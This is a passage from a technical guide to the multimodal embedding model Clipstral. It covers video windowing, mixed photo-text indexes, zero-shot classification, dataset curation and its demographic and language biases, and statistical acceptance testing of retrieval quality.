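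Even the 180,000 vectors fit on any laptop, so processing time matters more than storage. At 640 by 360 pixels, the graphics processor from the earlier estimate might handle 250 frames per second. At that rate, it would need about 40 minutes for the 10-second windows and a little over three hours for the 2-second ones.

A two-second event takes up only a fifth of a 10-second window, and the other eight seconds also influence the vector. A clip might score lower for the search "a man falls" because the man spends most of it walking. A two-second window contains less unrelated material but also less context, so it may show an open hand without the throw before it.

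Two-second windows have another drawback when events last about two seconds. Almost every event will start in one window and end in the next, so neither vector covers all of it. Overlapping windows solve this. If a four-second window starts every two seconds, any event of up to two seconds fits inside at least one window. In general, the longest event that is certain to fit is the window length minus the step between starts. This overlapping setup produces 180,000 vectors, the same number as two-second windows without overlap, so it is usually the better option for such events.

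With overlapping windows, a single event can fill several of the top ten places. The search software should merge neighbouring hits into one result, so it needs the recording's name and the start and end times stored with each vector. The operator doesn't have to save 180,000 separate video files. Sentence Transformers also accepts video as arrays of frames, so a program can decode a recording once and pass on one window at a time, if Clipstral's own code supports this.

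Fixed windows divide a video without regard to its content. Elastic's *AI video search*, a guide to building such a system with Jina AI's models, splits the footage by scene instead. This suits films and news reports, where a cut usually marks a change of subject. Footage from a fixed security camera may have no cuts all day, so overlapping windows work better there. Scenes that last several minutes need further splitting.

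### A dropped package in robot footage

A video model is a good way for a delivery company to find the moment when one of its robots dropped a package, because otherwise someone would have to watch hours of routine deliveries.

Window length also affects how likely a brief event is to appear in a frame. A package that falls one metre is in the air for about 0.45 seconds. The chance that at least one frame shows it falling is 12% with one-minute windows and 72% with 10-second windows. With 2-second windows, three or four frames show the fall.

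The search may succeed even if no frame shows the fall, because the package stays on the floor afterwards. The query "a package lying on the floor" could work better than "a robot drops a package", but it would also return packages that somebody put there on purpose. Telling dropped packages from placed ones takes frames from before and after the drop, and preferably during it. An operator could try both queries and look at the clips that rank near the top for both.

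Finding one dropped package wouldn't show how many others Clipstral misses, or how many harmless clips someone would have to watch to find the real drops. The system's usefulness to a robot fleet depends on those two numbers. The system would also need a minimum similarity score for raising an alarm, since a search returns the nearest clips even when the robots have dropped nothing.

To save computing time, the operator can search in two stages. The index contains 10-second windows, and for each query the system cuts the best 100 into 2-second pieces and embeds those. The 500 pieces contain 8,000 frames in total, which take about half a minute to embed at 250 frames per second. The second stage can pinpoint a drop only if the first stage ranked its window in the top 100.

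### Photos and texts in one index

A shop might want to put product photos and written descriptions in the same index. Clipstral allows this, but because of the modality gap, typed queries tend to favour the texts. Here are invented scores for the query "red bicycle":

| Stored item | Cosine similarity | Distance above the average for its type |
|---|---|---|
| Text: "How to repair a bicycle tyre" | 0.62 | 2.1 |
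| Text: "Red scooter for sale" | 0.55 | 1.3 |
| Photo of a red bicycle | 0.31 | 3.8 |
| Photo of a blue bicycle | 0.24 | 2.4 |

The only red bicycle ranks third by cosine similarity. The last column shows how many standard deviations each score is from the average for that type of item. The calculation uses assumed averages for text queries of 0.45 with texts and 0.12 with photos, and assumed standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.05. The photo of the red bicycle scores 0.19 above the photo average, or 3.8 standard deviations (0.19 / 0.05), which ranks it first.

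In an index with this fault, typed queries return pages of texts before the first photo, and photo searches return almost only photos. An index of only photos doesn't have this problem, because the gap lowers all the scores by a similar amount.

The easiest remedy is to keep separate indexes and show the best photos and the best texts side by side. If everything has to be in one list, the operator can adjust the scores as in the table, using averages from a few hundred typical queries. This works less well when one type is much more common. Among a million photos, some will score far above the photo average by chance and push good texts down the list. Videos could also have their own score range because they pass through an extra encoder, so it's worth comparing their scores with photo scores before mixing the two.

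A reranker doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hugging Face warns that its scores can also have different ranges for different types of input. In its example, the query describes a green car in front of a yellow building. The reranker gives the matching photo 0.94 and a sentence about a bright green Volkswagen in a driveway −1.25. The sentence should score lower because it doesn't mention a yellow building, but you can't tell from the example how much of the difference comes from the content and how much from the type of input.

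### Averaging a photo and a text

To combine a photo and a sentence in one query, an operator has to average their vectors. With *p* for the photo's vector, *t* for the text's and *x* for a stored item's, all of length 1, the item's score is:

score = (*p* · *x* + *t* · *x*) / |*p* + *t*|

The denominator is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect the order. Averaging the vectors therefore gives the same ranking as running two separate searches and adding the scores.

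The modality gap causes trouble here as well. Similarities between two photos are often high and vary a lot, while those between a text and a photo are low and close together, so the photo can dominate the sum. Suppose a customer uploads a photo of a blue chair and types "a red chair". The similarities are again invented:

| Stored photo | Similarity to the photo | Similarity to the text | Sum | Sum with text × 3 | Sum with text × 8 |
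|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chair in blue | 0.95 | 0.10 | **1.05** | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Same chair in red | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.02 | **1.46** | 2.56 |
| Different red chair | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.35 | **2.60** |

With equal weights, the search returns the blue chair. Tripling the text's weight puts the right chair first, but multiplying it by eight puts a different red chair first. The best weight depends on the products and the kind of request, so the operator has to find it by trial.

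A simple check is to search with the same photo of a chair and "red", then "green", then "yellow". The text has too little influence if the three lists are almost identical, and too much if the results have the right colour but no longer resemble the chair.

The text "a red chair" is better than "the same, but in red" because the text encoder has no access to the photo and can't resolve "the same". Requests such as "without armrests" are risky because the word "armrests" may shift the query towards chairs that have them.

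A reranker can help if it accepts a photo and text together, and Hugging Face notes that multimodal rerankers can score such combinations. The shop would use Clipstral to find the 200 products most similar to the photo, then have the reranker compare each one with the photo and the request. The shop wouldn't have to embed its catalogue again with another model. However, the reranker can only pick the red chair if it is among those 200, and running a 2-billion-parameter network 200 times per query may be too slow for a busy shop.

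## Classifying images and clips, and curating datasets

Clipstral can also sort an indexed collection into classes, and Mistral tags the model for zero-shot classification on Hugging Face. The search index already holds the photos' vectors, so the model only has to process the class descriptions, and trying a new set of classes on a million photos takes seconds.

### Zero-shot classification step by step

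The operator writes a phrase for each class and embeds the phrases. The software then computes the cosine similarity of every photo with every phrase and gives each photo the class with the highest score. This code does that for a photo archive, reusing `clipstral`, `vectors` and `files` from the search program:

```python
classes = {
    "bicycle": ["a photo of a bicycle", "a bicycle in the street"],
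    "scooter": ["a photo of a scooter", "a scooter in the street"],
    "wheelchair": ["a photo of a wheelchair", "a wheelchair in the street"],
}
names = list(classes)
class_vectors = np.stack([
    clipstral.encode_query(phrases, normalize_embeddings=True).mean(axis=0)
    for phrases in classes.values()
])

scores = vectors @ class_vectors.T
for file, row in zip(files, scores):
    best = row.argmax()
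    label = names[best] if row[best] >= 0.2 else "none of these"
    print(file, label)
```

The cut-off of 0.2 is only a placeholder.

A phrase usually works better than a single word, since image captions tend to be phrases. It also settles ambiguities. For example, "a construction crane" makes clear that the crane is a machine and not a bird.

The operator classifies video clips the same way, using phrases that describe actions, such as "a person loading a van". Each window of a long recording gets its own label, so the operator also needs a rule for combining them. One window labelled as loading is enough to show that a recording includes some loading, but the most common label may better describe the recording as a whole. Video labels need more checking than photo labels because Clipstral makes more mistakes on clips.

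### Several phrasings per class

The code averages the vectors of two phrasings, which gives each class the mean of their scores. The result then depends less on the wording of any one phrase. Averaging works badly, however, when a class includes things that look different. Suppose a courier company wants to separate damaged parcels from intact ones, and a photo shows a torn box. The scores are invented:

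| Class | Phrase | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged | "a torn cardboard box" | 0.29 |
| Damaged | "a crushed cardboard box" | 0.17 |
| Damaged | "a wet cardboard box" | 0.14 |
| Intact | "an intact cardboard box" | 0.24 |

The three phrases for damage average 0.20, so the photo gets the label "intact". If the software uses each class's highest score instead, the photo correctly gets the label "damaged". This rule favours classes with many phrases, because they have more chances of a high score by coincidence. Giving every class the same number of phrases reduces the problem.

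### "None of these"

Without a cut-off, even a photo of a sandwich gets one of the three labels, and converting the scores into probabilities doesn't prevent this. The scores in the table are again invented, and the probabilities come from the softmax function at a temperature of 0.01.

| Photo | Bicycle score | Scooter score | Wheelchair score | Probability of "bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 99.99% |
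| Sandwich | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 94% |

Softmax doesn't reflect how low the sandwich photo's scores are overall. A cut-off of 0.2 on the raw scores would put the photo under "none of these". Some phrases score fairly high with almost any photo, so each class may need its own cut-off.

Another option is to add classes for things likely to turn up by mistake, such as "a plate of food". A class called "something else" helps less, because that phrase doesn't describe what any photo shows. The software can also send a photo to a person when its top two classes score almost the same.

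### When a small trained classifier does better

Some classes are hard to put into words. A furniture maker may sort oak boards into grades that its staff recognize at a glance, but "a grade B oak board" probably means little to a general-purpose model. If the company has labelled photos, it can train a logistic regression on their vectors:

probability of grade B = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the photo's vector and σ is the sigmoid function. Training sets the 1,024 weights in *w* and the bias *b*, and leaves Clipstral unchanged. An ordinary processor can fit these 1,025 numbers to a few thousand photos in seconds.

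The weights can emphasize whatever separates the grades and ignore the rest of the picture, but they can also pick up coincidences. If staff photographed all the grade B boards in the afternoon, the classifier may learn to recognize afternoon light. With only a handful of examples per class, phrases are often safer. If Clipstral's vector contains no information about a hairline crack, no classifier that uses only the vector can detect it.

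An embedding model's zero-shot accuracy is a fair guide to how well a classifier trained on its embeddings will work. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIP models trained on different datasets. The models ranked almost the same with zero-shot classifiers as with trained ones, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Those models had similar designs, so the agreement may be weaker between models as different as Clipstral and Qwen3-VL-Embedding.

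### Ranking parts for an inspector

One of Mistral's demonstrations ranks 100 parts for defects. Ranking is easier than deciding which parts are defective, because it needs no cut-off.

If five of the 100 parts are defective and four of them are among the ten highest-scoring parts, an inspector who checks those ten finds four defective parts and misses one. Ten parts picked at random would contain 0.5 defective parts on average, so the ranking helps the inspector find eight times as many with the same number of checks. But a machine that rejected the same ten parts without an inspector would scrap six good ones and still let a defective one through.

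Whether one miss in five is acceptable depends on the product. A missed scratch on a phone case may lead to a refund, while a missed crack in a brake disc may cause an accident. To catch the fifth defect, the inspector would have to go further down the list without knowing where to stop. If the defective part is in 60th place, the ranking saves only 40 checks.

With a fixed top ten, the inspector also checks ten parts however many are defective, and so finds at most half the defects in a batch with 20 and checks ten good parts in a batch with none. With a cut-off on the score, the number of parts checked can vary with the batch. The company would have to set the cut-off using labelled parts and check it again after changing a lamp or camera, which could shift all the scores. It would also need many more than five defective parts to estimate the miss rate, since each of the five changes the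 estimate by 20 percentage points.

### Is there evidence that Clipstral can curate datasets?

Dataset curation means choosing which images, clips and captions to keep, usually to train another model. Mistral names it as one of Clipstral's uses, but the 37 benchmarks in its announcement measure only retrieval and classification, not curation results such as the accuracy of a model trained on data Clipstral selected. The evidence for curation with embeddings comes from other models, mostly versions of CLIP.

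### Removing near-duplicates

Copies of the same picture waste training time, and a model may memorize them. Software can find identical files by comparing checksums, but a resized, cropped or recoloured copy has a different checksum, so finding it requires embeddings.

*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a method for very large collections. The method embeds all the images, sorts the vectors into clusters and compares images only within each cluster. For 440 million images, this reduces the comparisons from 190 quadrillion to about 5 trillion. When several images in a cluster are more similar than a set threshold, the software keeps one and removes the others.

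The team tried this on LAION-440M, a collection of captioned images from the web. Half of the images had a near-duplicate with a similarity of at least 0.97. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another contained 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. The team then trained CLIP models from scratch on the full collection and on reduced versions. The accuracies are in percent.

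| Images used | Training steps | ImageNet | Mean of 24 tests | Mean of 6 tests with unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 68.7 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Half | 50% | 68.3 | 54.6 | 55.9 |
| Half | 75% | 69.2 | 55.1 | 56.4 |

With half the images and half the training, the model scored about half a point lower on ImageNet and as well or slightly better on the other measures, and with three quarters of the training it beat the original on all three. Removing images at random did much more harm. Finding the duplicates took about 1% of the computing needed to train on the full collection.

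Deduplication can remove too many images. When Abbas and colleagues removed 60% of the images, ImageNet accuracy fell to 66.9%. At looser thresholds, the software starts to mark images of different things as duplicates, such as two golden retrievers in two parks.

The choice of embedding model hardly mattered. When Abbas and colleagues repeated the 60% removal with vectors from a CLIP model trained on different data, the accuracy was 67.0% instead of 66.9%. Clipstral would therefore probably work too, although both models in that test were versions of CLIP. Which copy they kept also made almost no difference.

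More recent projects use the same method. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's video models, sorted clips into 10,000 clusters and removed about 30% of the training data as duplicates, keeping the highest-resolution copy of each clip. It also used the vectors to build a search engine for the training videos, which helped find problems in the data.

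NVIDIA offers software that applies these steps to text. *CuraWeb* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of removing everything above a fixed similarity threshold, such as 0.95, because this discards useful documents near the threshold. It proposes a weighted vote among pairs with similarities between 0.90 and 1 instead. Its tests use web pages, so they don't show how much an image collection would gain, but a fixed threshold poses the same problem for images.

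### Setting the duplicate threshold

Suppose a collection of one million images includes 20,000 duplicates. A threshold catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other images.

| | Number of images | Share flagged | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 20,000 | 95% | 19,000 |
| Other images | 980,000 | 0.5% | 4,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2.4% | 23,900 |

About a fifth of the flagged images (4,900 of 23,900) aren't duplicates, even though only 0.5% of non-duplicates are wrongly flagged. This share grows as duplicates become rarer. With only 2,000 duplicates in the million images, the same threshold would flag 6,890 images, and 72% of them would be wrong.

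Losing 4,900 good images out of a million hardly matters for a training set, but it would be a disaster if software deleted that many from a museum's archive. An archive should either flag possible duplicates and let a person decide, or hide the extra copies from search results while keeping the files.

The rate of wrong flags also rises as the collection grows, because every image has more chances to resemble another by accident. A threshold that wrongly flags 0.5% of a million images would wrongly flag nearly 5% of ten million images of the same kind. A threshold that looks safe on a small random sample can therefore be much too loose for the full collection. Abbas and colleagues tuned theirs on every image in a tenth of the clusters. This keeps most near neighbours together, so the sample gives a realistic estimate of the full collection's rate.

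They chose the threshold to reach a desired dataset size, which makes sense when the aim is to save computing time. Someone who wants to remove only true copies has to look at pairs just above and below the threshold. Photos taken in quick succession need care. In a series of ten, each photo may be nearly identical to the next, while the first and the tenth show different moments. If the software treats the whole series as one group, it may keep only one of the ten.

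### Dropping images whose captions don't match

Many captions on the web are useless for training. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the home pages of a million popular websites, in which about 11% of image descriptions were words like "text" or "blank", or otherwise failed to describe the picture. An operator can use an embedding model to score how similar each image is to its caption, then drop the lowest-scoring pairs.

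Gadre and colleagues built DataComp as a benchmark for such filters. Every participant starts with the same pool of image-caption pairs and chooses a subset. The benchmark then trains a CLIP model on that subset, with fixed code and compute, and tests it on 38 tasks. Differences in the scores should therefore come from the data. This table compares results, in percent, without filtering and after keeping the 30% of pairs that scored highest with an older CLIP model.

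| Pairs in the pool | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Retrieval | Mean of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | All | 2.5 | 11.4 | 13.2 |
| 12.8 million | Best 30% | 5.1 | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| 1.28 billion | All | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.7 |
| 1.28 billion | Best 30% | 57.8 | 46.6 | 52.9 |
| 12.8 billion | All | 72.3 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| 12.8 billion | Best 30% | 76.4 | 58.8 | 65.0 |

Filtering helped at every size. Models trained on filtered data went through it about three times, so they had as much training as the others. Random subsets of the pool didn't help, so the gain came from the filter's choice of pairs.

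Keeping roughly the highest-scoring 30% worked best for raw web data. A shop whose captions are mostly correct would throw away a lot of good material at that rate, and would do better to have someone check the lowest-scoring 1%. The similarity cut-off for the top 30% was 0.281 for one CLIP model and 0.243 for a larger one, so someone using Clipstral should choose a percentage to keep rather than copy a published cut-off.

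A more accurate embedding model isn't necessarily a better filter for training data. Hong and colleagues cite work by Fang and colleagues on Data Filtering Networks, which are models trained specifically to select data. Fang and colleagues found that filtering with a better-performing CLIP model didn't always lead to a better model trained on the filtered data. Clipstral's lead in retrieval is therefore weak evidence that it would select better training data than CLIP.

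*Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) presents UniFilter, which classifies image-caption data by quality, and compares it with CLIP similarity and a Data Filtering Network on DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs. Training on the pairs UniFilter selected considerably improved the model's retrieval.

These newer scores aren't comparable with those from 2023, probably because many of the web images have since disappeared. A filter that selects pairs by the words in their captions kept 31 million pairs in the original study but 24.8 million in the UniFilter study, and the mean score fell from 30.7% to 28.8%. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), which tests whether an AI agent can write and improve filters, recovered only 8.77 million of the 12.8 million pairs in the smallest pool. A fair test of Clipstral as a filter would have to rerun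 CLIP's filter on the same surviving images.

*Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that filtering can help even if the filtering model is trained only on the unfiltered dataset. Training the filter on additional data may be one reason filtering helps, but it can't be the whole explanation. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) examines the same question in experiments, and counts the examples used to train the filter as well as those used to train the final model. A company with unusual images, such as microscope pictures, might therefore benefit from a filter trained on its own collection, even if some of its captions are bad.

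A small vision-language model can also judge captions by reading them together with the image. In *Trust the Model* (2025), such a model rated 4,994 image-caption pairs from 1 to 10, and pairs with higher ratings also had higher CLIP similarities. The two methods broadly agree, but this doesn't show that the slower vision-language model is better. It may be worth the extra computing when details matter, since the 50 embedding models in *MIEB* had limited success at matching images with texts when there were misleading alternatives.

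### Which groups and languages the filter removes

Filtering by similarity changes who and what appears in a dataset. Hong and colleagues applied the 30% CLIP filter to DataComp's pool of 12.8 million pairs and compared the data before and after.

English captions made up 35.5% of the pool, and 48% of them passed the filter. Since the filter kept 30% of all pairs, only about 20% of the captions in other languages must have passed, which raised the English share to about 57%. Among the other languages, Western ones such as Spanish and Dutch had the highest pass rates.

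Hong and colleagues used Amazon's face-analysis software to guess the gender and age of people in a sample of the images, and studied the 11,000 images in which it found exactly one face. There were 42% more male than female faces before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Images of older women passed the filter less often than images of older men, while among children and teenagers, images of boys passed less often than images of girls. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" also passed less often than captions with other identity words.

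Smaller groups didn't always have lower pass rates. When the team used CLIP's own vectors to help group faces by race, images in the Black group passed most often, followed by the White group and then the Asian group.

All these figures for people depend on software's guesses, which are often wrong. The study also can't show what causes the differences. If websites in one country have better image descriptions, a working filter should pass more of their pairs. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the disparities still matter because many companies and researchers use the filtered datasets. The language gap is the easiest to explain, since CLIP learned from English captions.

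Removing duplicates can have similar effects. *FairDeDup*, a 2024 paper, examines how deduplication changes social biases in the trained models and modifies the SemDeDup method to reduce the harm.

Common benchmarks may not reveal such losses. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found that training on 100 billion examples brought little improvement on Western-centred tests such as COCO, but helped more with culturally diverse tasks and languages that have little training data. They also observed that quality filters based on CLIP can reduce a dataset's cultural diversity. Someone who judges a filter only by ImageNet and COCO could therefore unknowingly remove much of the material that matters to users outside the West.

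### What a multilingual encoder changes

An English-only model gives Hindi captions similarly low scores whether or not they fit their images, so filtering a dataset with it can remove many good captions. Clipstral was built for many languages and should keep far more of them. Its retrieval results in 36 languages support this indirectly, but they don't measure what it would remove as a filter.

Languages can still have different score ranges. Suppose correct English captions average 0.30 and equally accurate Thai captions average 0.26. A cut-off of 0.28 would remove most of the Thai captions and keep most of the English ones. To avoid this, the operator can rank each language's captions separately and keep the same percentage from each. This preserves the mix of languages, but it keeps too many bad captions in languages where they are common. A speaker of each language should check some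 examples near the cut-off.

A better text encoder also can't correct weaknesses in the image encoder. If Clipstral recognizes Italian dishes more reliably than Ghanaian ones, correct captions for Ghanaian food will score lower in every language. Without access to the training data, outsiders can't predict these gaps and have to find them by comparing what share of each group the filter removes.

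### Balancing a collection by clusters

Even a collection without duplicates or bad captions can contain too much of one thing. To balance it, the operator sorts the image vectors into clusters and limits how many items each cluster may contribute. Here is an invented shop catalogue with a limit of 10,000 photos per cluster:

| Cluster | Photos before | Share before | Photos after | Share after |
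|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes | 60,000 | 60% | 10,000 | 33% |
| Bags | 30,000 | 30% | 10,000 | 33% |
| Hats | 9,000 | 9% | 9,000 | 30% |
| Gloves | 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 3% |

Discarding 70,000 photos of shoes and bags triples the share of gloves, but the catalogue still has only 1,000 glove photos. Some of the discarded photos may show rare styles.

An equal limit also ignores how varied each cluster is. A model can learn what plain white socks look like from far fewer photos than it needs for street scenes. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (Kamal, Rusak and colleagues, 2024) therefore keeps more images from complex clusters and removes the most typical images first. A model trained this way, with 27.7% of the data and computing, beat one trained on the full LAION dataset by 1.1 points on ImageNet.

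Curators can also use clusters to tailor a dataset to a particular purpose. Gadre and colleagues sorted images with English captions into 100,000 clusters and kept only those closest to ImageNet's training photos. In the pool of 1.28 billion pairs, this raised accuracy on ImageNet from 45.9% to 57.2%, but the mean across all 38 tests rose only from 43.7% to 47.6%. Combining the clusters with the caption filter gave 63.1% on ImageNet and a mean of 53.7%.

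In the smallest pool, the same combination did worse than the caption filter alone, with a mean of 14.4% against 17.3%. Only 1.4 million pairs passed both filters, which was probably too few. Applying several filters at once is therefore risky for a small collection.

It is best to cluster images separately from texts, because the modality gap might split a mixed collection into photos and captions. *Multimodal Data Curation Through Ranked Retrieval*, by Muthukumar, Kotamreddy and colleagues, describes this gap as a problem for curation. Image clusters can also be misleading, for example if they separate white backgrounds from grey ones instead of shoes from bags, so the operator should look at a few pictures from each cluster.

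Duplicates should be removed before balancing. Otherwise, 307,000 copies of a flag would form their own large cluster, and a limit of 10,000 per cluster would still keep 10,000 copies. Small clusters also need checking, because they may contain black frames and broken files as well as rare subjects, and balancing increases the share of all three.

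## Testing the model on your own collection

Benchmarks can narrow the choice to two or three models, but only a test on your own photos and queries shows whether Clipstral is good enough. Cornelißen and oaoage both recommend one. For a first impression, Cornelißen suggests a few hundred images and a handful of typical queries. That is enough to rule out a plainly unsuitable model, but choosing between two good ones takes at least several hundred queries.

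### An acceptance test

It helps to write down before the test what result would be good enough, such as an R@1 at least five points above the current search system's. Once you have seen the result, it is easy to convince yourself that it is good enough.

The queries should be a random sample from the current system's log, because queries that a project team makes up tend to be tidier than real ones. If there is no log, future users can write down what they would search for, preferably before they see the photos, because otherwise they will describe the pictures in front of them. Logs are also biased, because people who are used to keyword search type "forklift red" but may write full sentences once a system can handle them.

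Next, someone has to mark the right results. Nobody can check a million photos for every query, so a common shortcut is to combine the top 20 results from each system, shuffle them, and have a person judge each one without knowing which system found it. For 500 queries and two systems, that is at most 20,000 judgments, or about 11 hours at two seconds each. A second person should also judge 50 of the queries. If the two often disagree, the instructions are too vague for the test to measure small differences between models.

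This code computes R@1 and recall at 10. Recall at 10 here means the share of queries with at least one correct photo in the first ten results. The code reuses `clipstral`, `vectors` and `files` from the search program.

```python
import csv

# relevant.csv has one row per right answer: query, file name
right = {}
with open("relevant.csv", encoding="utf-8", newline="") as f:
    for query, name in csv.reader(f):
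        right.setdefault(query, set()).add(name)

first, ten = [], []
for query, answers in right.items():
    q = clipstral.encode_query(query, normalize_embeddings=True)
    top = [str(files[i]) for i in np.argsort(-(vectors @ q))[:10]]
    first.append(top[0] in answers)
    ten.append(any(name in answers for name in top))

print("R@1:", np.mean(first), "Recall at 10:", np.mean(ten))
```

The test should also run the same queries through the current search system. Even a plain keyword search may do better than Clipstral on product numbers and names, which Clipstral is unlikely to match to a photo, so the comparison should cover each type of query as well as the overall results. Many companies will end up using both systems.

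An R@1 of 80% on 500 queries leaves 100 failures, few enough to look at one by one. If the right photo is in second place, a reranker may fix the problem. If an exact search finds the photo and the approximate index doesn't, the problem is in the index settings. A missed event in a long video may have fallen between two sampled frames. Some failures will turn out to be correct results that nobody had marked as correct.

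### Unmarked right answers

Suppose a company reuses old marks that cover only photos its keyword system once returned. Clipstral finds other photos that fit just as well, and the test counts them as wrong. The numbers here are invented, for 500 queries:

| System | First result already marked right | First result right but unmarked | R@1 before checking | R@1 after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
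| Keyword search | 370 | 5 | 74% | 75% |
| Clipstral | 360 | 45 | 72% | 81% |

Clipstral appears to be two points worse than the old system until someone checks the misses, after which it is six points better. The tester has to check both systems' misses, since checking only Clipstral's would bias the result in its favor.

### How precise the score is

The 500 queries are a sample of everything people might type, so another 500 would give a slightly different score. For a share *p* measured on *n* queries, the usual 95% interval is:

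*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 500, the standard error is 0.0179 and the 95% confidence interval is about 3.5 points either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. With 100 queries, it would be about 7.8 points either way. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many queries.

In Mistral's image retrieval tests, Clipstral beat its nearest rival of similar size by 2.7 points. A company that tested each model on a separate set of 500 queries would detect a gap of that size less than one time in five, because the uncertainty in the difference is about 5 points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the company would need about 3,600 queries per model.

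Running both models on the same queries is much more efficient, because queries that are easy or hard for both no longer add noise. Here is an invented result for 500 queries:

| | Other model right | Other model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clipstral right** | 375 | 40 |
| **Clipstral wrong** | 25 | 60 |

Clipstral's R@1 is 83% and the other model's is 80%. The 375 queries that both got right and the 60 that both got wrong don't help to separate them. That leaves 65 queries. If the models were equally good, each of the 65 would be like a coin toss, and the question is how often 65 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 25. McNemar's test approximates this:

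*z* = (40 − 25) / √(40 + 25) = 1.86

The p-value is about 0.06, so equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 16. An exact calculation gives 0.08. Both values are above the conventional limit of 0.05, but that doesn't mean the models are equal. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 6.1 points, so most of the plausible values favour Clipstral. Someone choosing between two models that cost the same to run could reasonably pick Clipstral on this evidence, but someone who would have to re-embed a large archive might want to test more queries first. With 1,000 queries and the same proportions, the p-value would be 0.009.

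If the models disagree on 13% of queries, as in the table, a paired test needs about 1,400 queries for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.7-point gap.

These calculations assume independent queries, so ten phrasings of one question count for less than ten different questions. The operator should also choose the image size and other settings using queries separate from the test queries. Otherwise, the final score will be too high, for the same reason that Mistral's best-setting scores are.

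### Tests for known weaknesses

A model can have a good average score and still fail almost completely on one kind of query. Dual encoders have several such weaknesses, and ordinary queries often don't expose them.

| Weakness | Queries to try | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | "a dog biting a man" and "a man biting a dog" | Both searches return the same photos in nearly the same order |
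| Negation | "a beach with no people" | Crowded beaches rank above empty ones |
| Counting | "two bicycles" and "five bicycles" | The number of bicycles in the results barely changes |
| Small objects | "a fire extinguisher on a factory wall" | The photo ranks high only if someone crops it to the extinguisher |
| Misleading text | "a crate of oranges" | A crate of potatoes with "oranges" printed on it comes first |
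| Fine distinctions in other languages | "a man feeding an elephant", in English and Japanese | The Japanese search also returns a man feeding a giraffe |

Mistral's announcement doesn't report testing Clipstral for any of these six weaknesses. The studies described below tested other models, so their results only suggest what to check in Clipstral.

Pairs of photos work best for testing word order, counting and languages. Each photo has its own caption, and the two captions differ in one detail. The model passes a pair if both correct combinations of photo and caption score higher than both incorrect ones. Random scores would pass one pair in six, so out of 30 pairs they would pass about five on average, and ten or more only about 2% of the time.

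### Word order, counting and small objects

For *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) generated 80 photo-like scenes with several objects and made such pairs by editing one thing at a time, such as a colour, a number or who does what to whom. This gave 1,776 pairs, and all 22 dual encoders they tested scored at or below chance. Only 8% of pixels change between the two pictures in a pair. Many of the same models do well on earlier benchmarks, where the pictures in a pair differ in 97% of their pixels on average and a model can succeed by recognizing the background.

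A model can score below chance when its scores barely change with the edit. Suppose the caption "a red tin" scores 0.31 with the red tin and 0.30 with the blue one, while "a blue tin" scores 0.28 and 0.29. Each caption scores slightly higher with the right picture, but "a red tin" is the higher-scoring caption for both pictures, so the pair fails. Random scores would pass more often because they wouldn't consistently lean towards one caption.

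Only 45 of the pairs swap roles, as in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so *CompoSET* tests attributes more than word order. Winoground, an older test, pairs captions that use the same words in a different order. CLIP-style models score only slightly above chance on it, according to *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025).

Counting looks even harder to fix. In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP passed 3.5% of pairs that differed in quantity, against 16.7% by chance. Matching pieces of the caption with pieces of the image raised the pass rate from 2.0% to 75.6% on pairs that differed in colour, but the best variant reached only 4.7% on quantity. A company that needs counts can run an object detector during indexing and store the numbers.

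*CompoSET* is only indirect evidence for small objects. 8% of a 1,000 by 750 pixel photo is an area about 245 pixels square, whereas a hard hat 30 pixels across covers about 0.1%. A direct test is to embed the same 100 photos at several sizes and record where each one ranks for a query about its small object. If the ranks improve with size, the operator has been shrinking the photos too much. If they don't, the model is probably losing the object when it combines all the patches into one vector.

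Cutting photos into tiles can help with small objects, such as a hat. A photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels gives 12 tiles of 1,000 by 1,000, each with its own vector, and the hat takes up a much larger share of its tile than of the whole photo. This takes 13 vectors per photo, including one for the full picture, and at least 16 times the computing of a single photo shrunk to 1,000 by 750 pixels.

Anyone whose archive lacks suitable pairs can make some with an image editor or generator, but has to check them. Delisle and Perona discarded 511 of their 2,287 attempted edits, often because the generator had also changed something else.

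### Negation

In *Know-Thy-Not*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) used SigLIP 2 to search for images with a car but no traffic light. The top five results all showed traffic lights. They also cite a test in which CLIP scored 82% on ordinary queries and 3% on negated ones.

They argue that more training won't easily solve this, because a single vector is a poor way to express "no". Imagine that one number in each vector stands for cars and another for traffic lights. One photo has 0.6 for cars and 0 for lights, and another has 0.6 and 0.5. The query has 0.8 for cars. Its number for lights decides the ranking:

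| Query's number for traffic lights | Score of the photo with only a car | Score of the photo with both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| −0.3 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

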